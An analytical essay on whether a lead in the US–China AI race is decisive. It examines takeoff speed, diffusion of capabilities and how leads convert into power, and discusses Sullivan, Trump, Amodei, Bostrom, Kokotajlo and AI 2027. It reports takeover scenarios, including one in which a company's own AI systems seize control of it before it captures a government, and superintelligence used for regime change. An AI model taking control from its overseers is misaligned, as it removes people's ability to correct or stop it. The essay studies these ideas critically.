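# Takeoff speed, timelines and the value of leading an AI race

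## What race policies assume, and the terms needed to test it

An AI race is a contest between states, or between companies, to be the first to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). When people talk about a race between states, they usually mean the United States and China. American governments of both parties have made staying ahead a goal, and in its name they have subsidised chip factories, restricted exports and, more recently, argued against regulation. This goal raises the question of what a country gains by reaching advanced AI some months before another.

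A lead in the AI race could be worth almost everything or very little. Some writers think AI will at some point improve so quickly that a head start of a few months would put the leader out of reach. Others expect progress slow enough for rivals to catch up before the leader has made much use of being first. Still others think a lead becomes entrenched over years, through money, chips and customers, without a sudden burst of progress. People who agree on who is ahead today can still disagree about which of these views is right.

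### What officials say a lead is for

The American case for a very large lead began with computer chips. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project*, Sullivan (2022) announced a change in the Biden administration's approach to export controls. Under the old approach, which he called a "sliding scale", the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. For foundational technologies, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". His examples were advanced logic and memory chips, and he did not apply the phrase to AI itself. But he grouped chips and AI together as computing technologies, which he credited with new economic growth and with driving military modernisation.

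The two rules imply different views of what a lead is worth. A lead of a couple of generations is a target that a country can meet, after which a larger lead adds little. A lead that is "as large as possible" has no stopping point, so aiming for it makes sense only if every further step ahead brings some benefit. Sullivan's reason was that such technologies are "force multipliers", meaning that an edge in them carries over into other fields. He also said that American technological leadership was not inevitable, and warned of a competitor ready to devote nearly limitless resources to overtaking the United States.

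President Trump's government widened the aim from chips to AI as a whole. His January 2025 order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Benton Institute copy), made it national policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Six months later, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) described the prize more fully. It said that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's AI standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, and it compared the contest to the space race, which America won. By "ecosystem" the plan appears to mean chips, models and applications, together with the people and allies who build on them. Having the largest ecosystem is different from being first to reach some level of capability, and a country could do either without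 the other.

In December 2025 Trump signed another order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), which made the stronger claim that leadership in AI would promote security and also "dominance across many domains".

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. When a reporter asked Trump the next day whether it should, he answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI, Says He Doesn't Want to Cede Edge to China* (2026). Trump was using the value of the lead as a reason not to slow down. At the end of the month he ordered a change of vocabulary, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced, and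 his officials now say "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI. He then put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force to keep America ahead. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", as Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* reported.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a more defensive reason in a television interview in November. He blamed Chinese models for AI-based attacks and argued that the best protection was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier, saying "We must stay ahead" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*, The Epoch Times). Trump told reporters the same day that whoever wins SI wins.

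None of these sentences specifies how long the lead would last. If a rival reaches the same capability eight months later, it is not obvious why the listed benefits (standards, growth and military strength) should go only to the first country. The unstated premise is that the lead lasts. It would also be enough for the leader to use a brief lead to gain something that outlasts it. A technical standard is a modest example, since the world may keep using it long after the country that set it has lost its technical edge.

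The comparison with the space race hides this premise. Only one country could be first to land on the Moon, but a second country can reach the same level of AI capability and then has that capability in full. Trump's foreword to the Action Plan suggests a different kind of contest, because its aim is to "achieve and maintain" dominance, and maintaining dominance has no end point. Bessent's remark suggests the same kind of contest. Clayton's fear of coming second depends on the premise as much as the hope of coming first does, because a rival's head start is dangerous if it lasts, or if the rival can do something irreversible while ahead.

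Officials assume that export controls and protection against theft can make a lead last long enough, not that it will last on its own. Whether they are right depends on several different things that the word "race" lumps together.

### When advanced AI arrives, and how fast it moves

*Timelines* are estimates of when a stated level of advanced AI will arrive. For example, a forecaster might give an even chance that by 2032 some system will be able to do any job that a person does at a computer. The stated level matters as much as the date, because two forecasters whose dates are ten years apart may agree about the technology but have different levels in mind.

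*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. *Takeoff speed* is how long that period lasts, or how fast capability doubles during it. These two definitions are equivalent once "far beyond" is given a fixed meaning. If it means ten doublings on some agreed measure, or about a thousandfold increase, then takeoff lasts ten months if capability doubles every month and ten years if it doubles every year.

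People who expect a fast takeoff usually expect an *intelligence explosion* to cause it. This is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research, the research produces better AI, and progress accelerates. It is best to distinguish this loop from takeoff speed, because takeoff could still be slow if the loop were weak or ran into shortages of chips and electricity.

Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a given level of capability, and takeoff speed is how fast it improves from there. AI could reach human level in 2028 and take fifteen more years to go far beyond it, or reach human level in 2050 and take six months. Expecting advanced AI soon therefore doesn't commit someone to a view about the year after it arrives, though people in public debate often treat "soon" and "fast" as the same opinion.

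The word "gradual" causes a similar confusion, because some people use it to mean slow progress and others use it to mean smooth progress. *Continuous progress* is progress without sudden jumps, but it can still be very fast. If an AI system's capability, on some agreed measure, doubles every month for a year, it grows 4,096-fold, even though each month's result is predictable from the trend. If capability doubles once a year instead, the growth curve has the same shape, but the same increase takes twelve years.

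A takeoff could also be discontinuous but slow. A single discovery could make systems eight times as capable overnight, and nine yearly doublings could follow. That path also ends at 4,096 times the starting capability, but it takes nine years, which is slow compared with the one-year case.

The smoothness of AI progress and its speed affect a race in different ways. A sudden jump can give the lead, without warning, to an actor that was level with its rivals or behind them a week earlier. Under continuous progress, a rival that is slightly behind has slightly worse systems at every moment and can see roughly what is coming. Whether that foresight helps depends on how fast progress is. A government that needs three years to build a chip factory gains little from an accurate forecast of the next twelve months. So an argument that progress will be continuous does not settle whether a lead matters,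 and someone can reject sudden jumps and still think that a small lead would be decisive.

### How to measure a lead

The *leader* is the state or company that is ahead in AI capability, and the *follower* is the rival behind it. There are two ways to express the distance between them.

The *clock-time lead* is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. If an American company finishes a system in January and a Chinese company first matches it in September, the American company's clock-time lead in January was eight months. In January, people can only forecast this number, and they often do so just by assuming that the previous gap still holds.

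The *capability ratio* is how many times more capable the leader is than the follower at a given time, on a stated measure. If the leader's best system can handle programming tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, and the follower's can handle two-hour tasks, the ratio is four when measured by task length. The same two systems might look almost equal on another measure, such as the share of exam questions they answer correctly.

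Converting a lead in months into a lead in capability, or the reverse, requires knowing the pace of progress, since the faster capability grows, the larger the ratio that a given number of months represents. Officials who speak of a "large" lead don't specify which kind they mean. Sullivan's "couple of generations" mixes the two, because a generation of chips is both a stretch of time and a step in performance. The ambiguity matters only if the rate of progress changes, because a country could then keep the same lead in months while its lead in capability grew or shrank.

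### What wears a lead down, and what makes it count

*Diffusion* is the spread of the leader's technology to others by publication, trade, imitation, staff moves or theft. One example is under dispute in American courts. As a federal prosecutor in New York, Clayton announced a case against three people whom he accused of conspiring to divert American servers with restricted AI chips to China. Cybernews' *US intel chief says Americans should be "proud" China gained access to* describes a November 2026 interview in which he said that, on the facts alleged in the indictment, China did appear to have had access to such chips. The allegations are unproven and he gave no quantities, so the case illustrates a channel for diffusion but is little help in estimating how much technology passes through it.

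Some diffusion is the leader's own choice. The American government restricts China's access to high-end chips to keep its advantage, but it has licensed some sales, including Nvidia's H200 processor, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI as experts* noted. In the Action Plan, the White House also encourages open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, on the grounds that they could become global standards. That may well be right, but followers can download them too, so pursuing this expected benefit of leading also narrows the lead. President Xi Jinping of China favours wider diffusion, a position that suits a follower, whatever his other reasons. He told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country", as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence',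 Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

*Conversion* means turning a lead in AI capability into military, economic or political power. An army that has better AI than its opponent, and that uses it to find and hit targets sooner, has converted its lead; one that leaves the software in a pilot project has not. An executive order of June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, includes the flat statement that advanced AI capabilities "make our Nation stronger". The Action Plan is more careful on this point. There the White House put the bottleneck in slow adoption, particularly in large, established organisations, more than in any shortage of models or tools, and named healthcare as a laggard. It also asked the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to keep comparing how far American, competing and hostile security services had adopted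 AI. (Economists often use "diffusion" for this kind of adoption inside a country. Here it means spread to rivals only, and adoption at home is part of conversion.)

The value of a converted lead depends on what the leader gains from it. The mildest result is a *first-mover advantage*, a gain from being first that may be temporary. For example, a company that signs up most of a country's hospitals before its competitors have a product may lose its advantage when the contracts run out. RAND, an American research organisation, uses *decisive economic advantage* to mean an economic lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. This would happen if a leader used its AI profits to buy more chips, earned more profits with those chips, and left the follower further behind in each round.

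The most extreme advantage is a *decisive strategic advantage*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a technological or other superiority large enough to allow complete world domination. A state that could disarm every other nuclear power without fear of retaliation would have one.

The official statements fall at different points on this range. Setting standards and gaining broad economic benefits requires only a first-mover advantage, perhaps renewed several times. Trump's "Whoever wins AI wins" sounds much closer to Bostrom's idea, although he has not said what the winner wins. The distinction affects policy because a country might reasonably accept large risks to gain a decisive advantage, or to deny one to a rival, that it would not accept for a few years of strong exports.

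### The four quantities

The value of a lead depends on four quantities: its length, the pace of progress, the rate of diffusion and the success of conversion. If capability doubles only once in several years, a country with the eight-month lead described earlier spends those months with systems slightly better than the follower's. If capability doubles every few weeks, the leader's systems are many times better. In either case, a stolen copy of the leader's model could cut the lead to a few weeks. If ministries and firms need two years to put a new system to use, the follower will have matched it before the leader has gained much from it, unless AI speeds up adoption or the leader's next systems are already on the way. A favorable value for one quantity cannot always make up for an unfavorable value for another, since a country that fails to convert its lead gains nothing from it, however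 long the lead is.

The arrival date is not on the list because it matters through its effect on who leads and by how much. If advanced AI arrives in 2028, the United States and China will have roughly the chips, factories and researchers they have now. If it arrives in 2045, the follower will have had almost two decades to build its own chip industry, and the leader will have had as long to extend its lead. A different country might be ahead by then. An early arrival may also be associated with a fast takeoff, or with a slow one, but that is a claim about the pace of progress and needs its own evidence. The date makes no further difference once the lead, the pace of progress, and the rates of diffusion and conversion are fixed.

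## How the pace of progress changes the size of a lead

The pace of progress links a lead in months to a lead in capability. If *L* is the clock-time lead and *d* is the time capability takes to double, both in months, then

capability ratio = 2^(L/d)

A follower *L* months behind has the capability the leader had *L* months ago. If capability doubles every *d* months, the leader's has doubled *L/d* times since then, so the leader is 2^(*L/d*) times as capable as the follower. The eight-month lead from the earlier example makes the leader about 1.6 times as capable if capability doubles once a year, 4 times if it doubles every four months, and 256 times if it doubles every month.

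A four-month lead gives the same ratio in 2028 as in 2045 if capability doubles at the same rate in both years, because the formula does not include the arrival date.

The formula holds if both actors follow the same path and the pace has been steady for the last *L* months. When the pace changes, counting doublings directly is safer, because a leader that is *n* doublings ahead is always 2^n times as capable.

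### The same speed-up can widen a lead or leave it alone

In a simple example, a leader is four months ahead and both sides double their capability every four months, so the leader is twice as capable as its rival. The leader's progress then speeds up until its capability doubles every month. These numbers were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, and nobody has estimated them for real countries or companies.

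Suppose the follower goes through the same speed-up four months later, because it has to make the same discoveries itself. In the first four months the leader doubles its capability four times, a 16-fold increase. The follower, still at the old pace, doubles once. The leader started out twice as capable as the follower, so it is now 2 × 16 / 2 = 16 times as capable. After that both double monthly and the ratio stays at 16. The lead in clock time stays at four months throughout, because the follower reaches every level four months after the leader.

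If both sides instead speed up on the same day, perhaps because someone published the advances behind the speed-up, the lead in months shrinks but the ratio between the two systems stays at 2. The follower still needs one doubling to reach the leader's present level, but a doubling now takes one month instead of four, so the lead falls from four months to one.

Most real cases probably lie somewhere between these. Suppose the leader's pace rises from 0.25 doublings a month to 1, and the follower gets 90% of that gain. The follower's pace then rises from 0.25 to 0.925 doublings a month, so the leader pulls away by 0.075 doublings a month, or 0.9 over a year. Added to its initial lead of one doubling, that puts the leader 1.9 doublings ahead, a ratio of about 3.7.

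The clock-time lead in this case is about 1.9 months, which is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The follower, at its own slower pace, would need about 2.05 months to reach the leader's current level. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) calls the first quantity "calendar lag" and the second "catch-up time". They are equal when both sides move at the same steady pace, but can differ greatly when one side stops.

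In the most extreme case, the follower gets none of the speed-up. After a year, the leader has doubled 12 times and the follower 3 times, and the gap is 10 doublings.

| Who speeds up | Capability ratio after a year | Clock-time lead after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 2 | 1 month |
| Leader fully, follower by 90% as much | 3.7 | about 2 months |
| Both, but the follower four months late | 16 | 4 months |
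| Leader only | 1,024 | 40 months, at the follower's old pace |

The leader moves at the same speed in every row, so the rows differ only in how much of the speed-up reaches the follower, and when. Sharing has to be quite thorough to keep the ratio down. A leader that shares two-thirds of the speed-up ends the year 16 times as capable as the follower, the same as if the follower had received all of it four months late. With 90% sharing, however, the lead in months recovers very slowly. It would take 40 months to return to four months, and by then the leader's capability would have grown about a trillionfold, so progress would presumably have hit some limit first.

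Leaders partly control how much they share. In 2019 OpenAI published details of the architecture, data and algorithms behind its language model GPT-2, but in 2023 it published almost no such details about GPT-4. Pilz, Heim and Brown used this contrast in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) to argue that advances in algorithms were increasingly staying inside the leading companies. They thought such advances now spread mainly through leaks, staff moves and independent rediscovery, but they did not estimate what share still gets out.

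### When progress slows down

The same arithmetic applies when progress slows. Suppose the doubling time lengthens from four months to twelve. If the follower slows down four months after the leader, the clock-time lead stays at four months, but the ratio falls from 2 to 2^(4/12), or about 1.26. If both slow down at the same time, the clock-time lead triples to twelve months even though the ratio stays at 2.

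If only the leader slows down, it loses a sixth of a doubling every month, and the follower catches up after six months. Trump's refusal in September to slow down for safety makes the most sense in this case. If Chinese developers slowed down too, the ratio would stay the same.

If the leader stops, a follower that is six months behind and has been copying it will probably need more than six months to catch up, because a leader that makes less progress also gives the follower less to copy. In Gan's model, the follower's speed is *a + δG*, where *a* is the contribution of its own research, *G* is the gap to the leader and *δ* is the share of that gap that diffusion closes each month. Gan measures the gap as a difference on a capability index, not as a ratio. Once the leader stops, diffusion slows as the gap shrinks, until only the follower's own research is left. If *a* is constant, the follower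 catches up in ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ* months, where *G* is the gap when the leader stops. In Gan's main scenario, a follower six months behind takes twelve months.

Both of those figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan fitted the rest of the model to them. The model then implies that diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress, but that share follows from the assumptions and nobody has measured it. The direction of the effect looks more reliable. The follower caught up in 7.6 months when Gan gave it more research of its own and cut diffusion to 41% of its initial progress, and in 6.0 months, the same as its lag, when there was no diffusion.

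A lead measured in months can shrink even while the capability gap stays the same. Gan considers a pause in which both sides stop improving their systems but keep installing chips, with computing power doubling every six months. A follower that secretly restarted after a year would catch up in 8.6 months instead of 12, and after two years in 5.7, because it would have more computing power.

### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

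The best-known argument that gradual progress could still produce a decisive lead had trouble with the difference between these two kinds of lead. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo 2019) responded to people who thought no single project could pull far ahead without a sudden jump. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, accepted their picture of a "soft" takeoff for the sake of argument. He took that picture from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

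Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. No state ever got 30 years ahead of the others, but one that had could have conquered them. Kokotajlo reasoned that if progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a sufficient lead would shrink in proportion, from 30 years to between 0.3 and 3 years.

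He divided both *L* and *d* in the formula by the same number, which leaves their ratio unchanged. That step is sound, but the thirty-year figure is drawn from great powers, and a company would start from a much smaller base.

He used a toy model to argue that a project could build up and keep such a lead. In the model, every project can use public innovations and can also hoard some of its own. The project with the largest hoard can draw on the most innovations, so it innovates fastest and its hoard grows fastest, even though the rest of the world combined produces more. Leaks and spying would shrink the hoard, but he expected them to increase only slightly, because people and institutions would be much the same as before. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. He also did not expect more pressure to sell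 the technology early, since investors and parent companies already funded AI laboratories through years of losses. He put the chance that a single project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more, but stressed that he was not very confident.

His example was weaker than the general argument. He imagined a one-year lead that narrows to six months midway through takeoff, and equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At the speedup he assumed, 10 to 100 times, six months correspond to only 5 to 50 years. Reaching the thirty-year mark would require progress at least 60 times as fast, which is in the upper part of that range.

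In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), from around January 2021, Kokotajlo withdrew the central step of his argument. He had assumed that a three-year lead at the start would still be a three-year lead once everything sped up. This confused a lead in clock time with a lead in ideas, which is the number of ideas a project has that its rival lacks. If everyone innovates ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

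He explained the mistake with two identical cars that enter a motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car still reaches the motorway three seconds after the first. If they accelerate at 3 metres per second squared to a final speed of 30 metres per second, the first car is 13.5 metres ahead when the second sets off and 90 metres ahead when both are at full speed. The second car corresponds to the follower that goes through the speed-up four months late. In this case, each project makes its own progress and keeps it to itself.

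Kokotajlo thought it more realistic that a leading project would find perhaps 10% of its new ideas in-house and take the other 90% from public research. This is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally and supplies 90% of the first car's acceleration. The first car's lead then grows slightly in distance but shrinks dramatically in time. He now thought that keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century.

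In a comment on the review, Tom Davidson, a researcher who models takeoff speeds, asked whether the ability to gain a decisive advantage might depend on the leader's lead in ideas, which can stay the same even as its lead in months shrinks. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and admitted that his model was "a bit janky". He would have liked to see data on whether the number of years needed for dominance had fallen in step with the growing output of ideas.

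The worked cases support Davidson's point. When both sides speed up, the lead in months falls to a quarter, but so does the lead needed for a given ratio, and the leader is as far ahead in capability as before. The correction therefore removes the reason for thinking that shared acceleration turns an ordinary lead into a decisive one, though it doesn't show that acceleration hurts the leader.

Kokotajlo kept much of his original view. He still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years during a soft takeoff would probably be decisive, and that leads of that size were fairly common in technology. He also thought that a single company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. He gave no calculation for this, but roughly adapting the earlier arithmetic puts a leader that keeps 30% of the speed-up to itself 3.7 doublings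 ahead after a year, a ratio of about 13.

Christiano had agreed that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that he was imagining a company taking over the American government from inside, through lobbying and activism strengthened by AI, rather than going to war with it. He thought its own AI systems would probably have taken control of the company first.

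### Whether copying speeds up too

One commenter on the review thought the correction went too far, because technology might speed up abruptly while leaks, theft and spying, which depend more on people and institutions, sped up much less. A leader could then hoard more than leaders did in earlier accelerations. Kokotajlo recognised this as his own reasoning from 2019. He agreed it would be a factor but was unsure whether it would offset the automatic shrinking of the lead. He said a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely this time than in the past.

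If the follower copies every advance four months late, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's reaches 16 once capability doubles monthly. If copying speeds up as much as research does, the delay shrinks to one month and the ratio stays at 2. So the disagreement is largely about whether the time a follower needs to copy an advance falls as fast as the time the leader needs to make the next one.

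Secrecy delays rivals in learning what the leader has done, and that delay need not shrink as research gets faster. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can see each other's internal systems only after a lag. In its model, a longer lag lets a company build a larger lead before its rival can respond. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that operations less ambitious than stealing a model's weights (its trained parameters) could still eliminate a substantial part of the leader's lead. AI might also help spies, or the people trying to stop them. In 2019 Kokotajlo said he would love to see someone study this in depth, and that he wasn't particularly confident of his own answer.

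A follower that steals the leader's methods also needs the resources to use them. If it has only a fraction of the leader's chips, it may have to wait a long time before it can copy the next system, while a follower that already has enough chips could start at once. The Soviet atomic bomb was delayed at least partly by a similar shortage, since the Soviet Union had to produce its own plutonium as well as obtain the design.

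### When progress reaches a plateau

The examples so far assume that capability doubles indefinitely. Suppose instead that it reaches a ceiling, beyond which further work adds little. If the follower speeds up four months late and the leader hits the ceiling in month 12, the ratio climbs from 2 to 16 in the first four months and stays there for eight. The leader then stops improving while the follower keeps doubling, so the ratio falls to 8 in month 13, then to 4 and 2, and the two are level by month 16. A real ceiling would probably take effect gradually, with the doubling time *d* growing longer. *L/d* would then shrink towards zero and the ratio would fall back towards 1, even if the follower stayed four months behind throughout.

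Pilz and colleagues describe a similar process in terms of cost. As training gets cheaper, more actors can afford to reach a given level of performance, and the biggest spenders can reach higher levels than before. Those spenders stay ahead while everyone improves, unless performance has a ceiling, in which case smaller actors narrow the gap once the leaders reach it.

Their examples of ceilings come from narrow tasks. Software for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left the leader little room to improve. A voice-controlled application that needs only a fixed set of commands gains nothing from learning rare words. These examples offer little guidance on where a general system would stop improving, or whether it would, because tasks like research and military planning have no obvious perfect score.

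If there is a ceiling, though, the leader has to use its lead in capability before the follower reaches the ceiling too, and faster progress leaves less time to do so. Suppose the ceiling is 12 doublings above the leader's starting point. At the old pace of one doubling every four months, the leader reaches it after 48 months and the follower after 52, and the leader is twice as capable until it gets there. If both speed up to one doubling a month at the same time, the leader is ahead for only 13 months and is never more than twice as capable. If the follower speeds up four months late, the leader is ahead for 16 months and is 16 times as capable for half of them.

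The value of a lead therefore depends on more than speed, because the leader's pace is the same in the last two cases. Whose progress speeds up and how soon the other side follows determine whether a short window also offers a large advantage.

A leader may be able to use the window to gain an advantage that outlasts it. Pilz and colleagues mention customers who stay because switching is costly. In 2023, Google was building its chatbot Bard into its search engine and office software, so users might have kept it even if rivals' models had become just as good. A small edge can also be valuable in contests where only relative performance counts, such as high-speed trading. But the leader has to make these gains before the window closes, and a ministry with the two-year delay from the earlier example would miss even the 16-month window.

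## The case that a fast takeoff makes a small lead decisive

A leader wouldn't have to worry about running out of time to use its lead if it could finish its takeoff before its rivals began theirs. Nick Bostrom analyzed this possibility in *Superintelligence* (2014) by comparing how long the takeoff lasts with how far behind the nearest rival is.

### The gap and the takeoff

Bostrom measured takeoff from the point when a machine roughly matches the general intellectual ability of an ordinary adult with access to modern information and tools. He set the endpoint at "strong superintelligence", a level far above the combined intellectual capability of present-day humanity.

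Bostrom estimated the gap between rivals from six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union had competed. The second country trailed the first by 49 months on the fission bomb, 36 on the fusion bomb, 60 on missiles with several independently aimed warheads, four on both satellites and intercontinental missiles, and one on putting a person into space. He concluded that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically important projects. His sample is small and oddly split, with three gaps under five months and three of at least three years.

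A fast takeoff, in his terms, lasts minutes to days, or at most weeks. That is shorter than nearly any gap on his list, so he thought the first project would almost certainly finish before another had started. A slow takeoff lasts decades or longer. Several projects would then go through it at the same time, and although all of them would become enormously more capable, none would ever be far enough ahead to dominate the rest.

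A moderate takeoff, lasting months or years, might or might not give the leader a decisive advantage. Bostrom imagined a leader that enters a year-long takeoff six months before its rival, so the two takeoffs overlap for half a year. He supposed that each project takes nine months to reach the "crossover", after which the AI system does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to finish. The leader would then finish in month 12, three months before the follower reached its own crossover. Bostrom thought this would give the leader enough time to disable the competing project, so he considered a decisive advantage likely "even if the takeoff is not fast", as quoted in a reader's summary of *Superintelligence*.

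### Why the last stretch might be so short

Bostrom described the speed of a system's improvement as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Progress speeds up when effort grows or recalcitrance falls.

Bostrom gave several reasons to expect low recalcitrance around human level. A developer could buy more computers and run more copies of the system. A machine that read as well as a ten-year-old, but thousands of times faster, could get through the Library of Congress in a few weeks. These reasons look weaker now than in 2014. The point about reading applied to a system that reached human level before absorbing the world's text, but developers now train models on much of the internet from the start. Bostrom also conceded that a project which already needed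 expensive supercomputers could not cheaply multiply its computing power, and today's leading developers are in that position.

That leaves the feedback from AI to AI research, which he illustrated with a simple model. Before the crossover, human effort is constant and the system's capability doubles every 18 months. Recalcitrance is inversely proportional to capability, so each gain makes the next one easier. After the crossover, the system's own contribution grows as well. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 18 months capability has grown a thousandfold.

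Bostrom's curve has no follower, but we can add one that goes through the same stages six months later. In the table, 1 is the capability level at the crossover.

| Months after the leader's crossover | Leader | Follower | Capability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 15 | 8.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 17 | 25 | 3.2 | 7.9 |
| just under 18 | 1,000 | 3.8 | about 260 |

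The leader is six months ahead in every row. The follower looks like a serious competitor for more than a year, and the leader gains nearly all of its advantage in the last few weeks. If a takeoff followed this curve, early measurements of the gap would be little help in predicting how it ends. This also makes the view hard to test in advance.

The result depends on recalcitrance continuing to fall. If it stayed constant, growth after the crossover would be exponential and the ratio between the two projects would settle at a fixed value. Bostrom offered the model only as an illustration, admitted that nobody knew the shape of the recalcitrance curve, and did not rule out a slow takeoff. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, wrote in *Superintelligence 6* that the case for a fairly fast takeoff was one of the book's most controversial arguments, and she did not think it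 held.

### Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027*

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to specific dates and countries in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). According to an unofficial *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do any remote job, by about 2027. He expected AGI to speed up AI research so much that vastly superhuman systems would follow about a year later.

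A one-year takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's definition, so Aschenbrenner's argument requires either a longer lead or a takeoff in which most of the gains come near the end. He compared a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the advantage the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. With a one-year takeoff, a follower more than a year behind would reach AGI after the leader had superintelligence. If the lead were a few months, the two takeoffs would overlap, and the lead could be decisive only if most of the gains came late, as in Bostrom's example.

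Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence would bring power by speeding up every field of science and technology, including weapons. *The Free World Must Prevail*, his chapter on China, opens with the claim that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage". He did not assume that the United States would be far ahead by then. He wrote that China was not out of the game, and he thought a stolen copy of an AGI's weights could wipe out the American lead.

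*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a much smaller gap. A fictional American company automates programming and then AI research, and gets from there to superintelligence in about a year. Its Chinese rival steals one of its models and is only about two months behind at the story's turning point. Those two months matter because research has sped up so much that the leader would make years of ordinary progress in that time.

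In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's co-authors, explained the last step by comparing superintelligence to nuclear weapons. A country that gets them a year before its enemy can use them while the enemy cannot respond in kind, or wait and lose the advantage. He thought the first country to get superintelligence would have a strong incentive to use it, perhaps for a "bloodless regime change". The analogy shows how a temporary monopoly could matter, but, as Alexander noted, the United States did not attack while it alone had the bomb.

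Officials have adopted the conclusion that a small lead is decisive without the premise that takeoff will be fast. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that every month therefore counted, as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. But a lead of that size makes every month count only if something decisive can happen within six to nine months. If takeoff lasts ten years, losing one month of the lead makes very little difference to the leader.

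### Amodei on chips and on pacing

Dario Amodei's version of the argument depends more on access to chips than on being months ahead. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that came close to American ones at a lower cost, which raised doubts about American export controls. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei estimated that DeepSeek's V3 model performed about as well as American models seven to ten months older. He thought its lower cost was roughly in line with the existing trend, in which the cost of reaching a given level of performance fell about fourfold a year.

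Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" in 2026 or 2027, and thought building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. Several American companies would have the chips. If China had them too, the world would be bipolar, and he feared that China might then pull ahead by putting more of its talent, money and industry into military uses. If China could not get them, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while. Because AI can eventually help to build better AI, he wrote, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

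That sentence is his whole argument from takeoff, and he hedged it by calling the durable advantage a possibility and saying it was unclear whether a world with one leader would last. He also didn't say how long the takeoff would take, so it can't be compared with the seven to ten months. He did explain why better methods alone might not let China catch up. He expected companies on both sides to adopt DeepSeek's efficiency gains and spend the savings on larger models, which would leave the advantage with whoever had the most chips. He argued that smugglers might hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but could hardly hide a hundred billion dollars' worth.

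By September 2026, Amodei believed that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its successors (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). How strong this effect is remains disputed. He wanted companies to slow down, but only by an amount "limited by the lead" over authoritarian states, chiefly China (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If American companies slowed by more than that, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead and could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

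Amodei therefore treats the lead as a limited amount of time that can be used for safety work. In *The Race to What?*, the education writer Stefan Bauschard (2026) objected that this left out most of the argument. He asked in which capabilities China would lead, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would result in military domination. Bostrom's comparison could help answer the question about duration, but only with an estimate of how long the takeoff lasts. Without that estimate, the comparison can't distinguish the danger of a one-month Chinese lead from that of a three-year lead.

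### Why copying might not keep up

Kokotajlo points out that shared research shrinks a lead, as measured in months. This is a problem for all these versions of the argument, because the leader may then not finish early. People who hold the fast-takeoff view answer that much less research would be shared.

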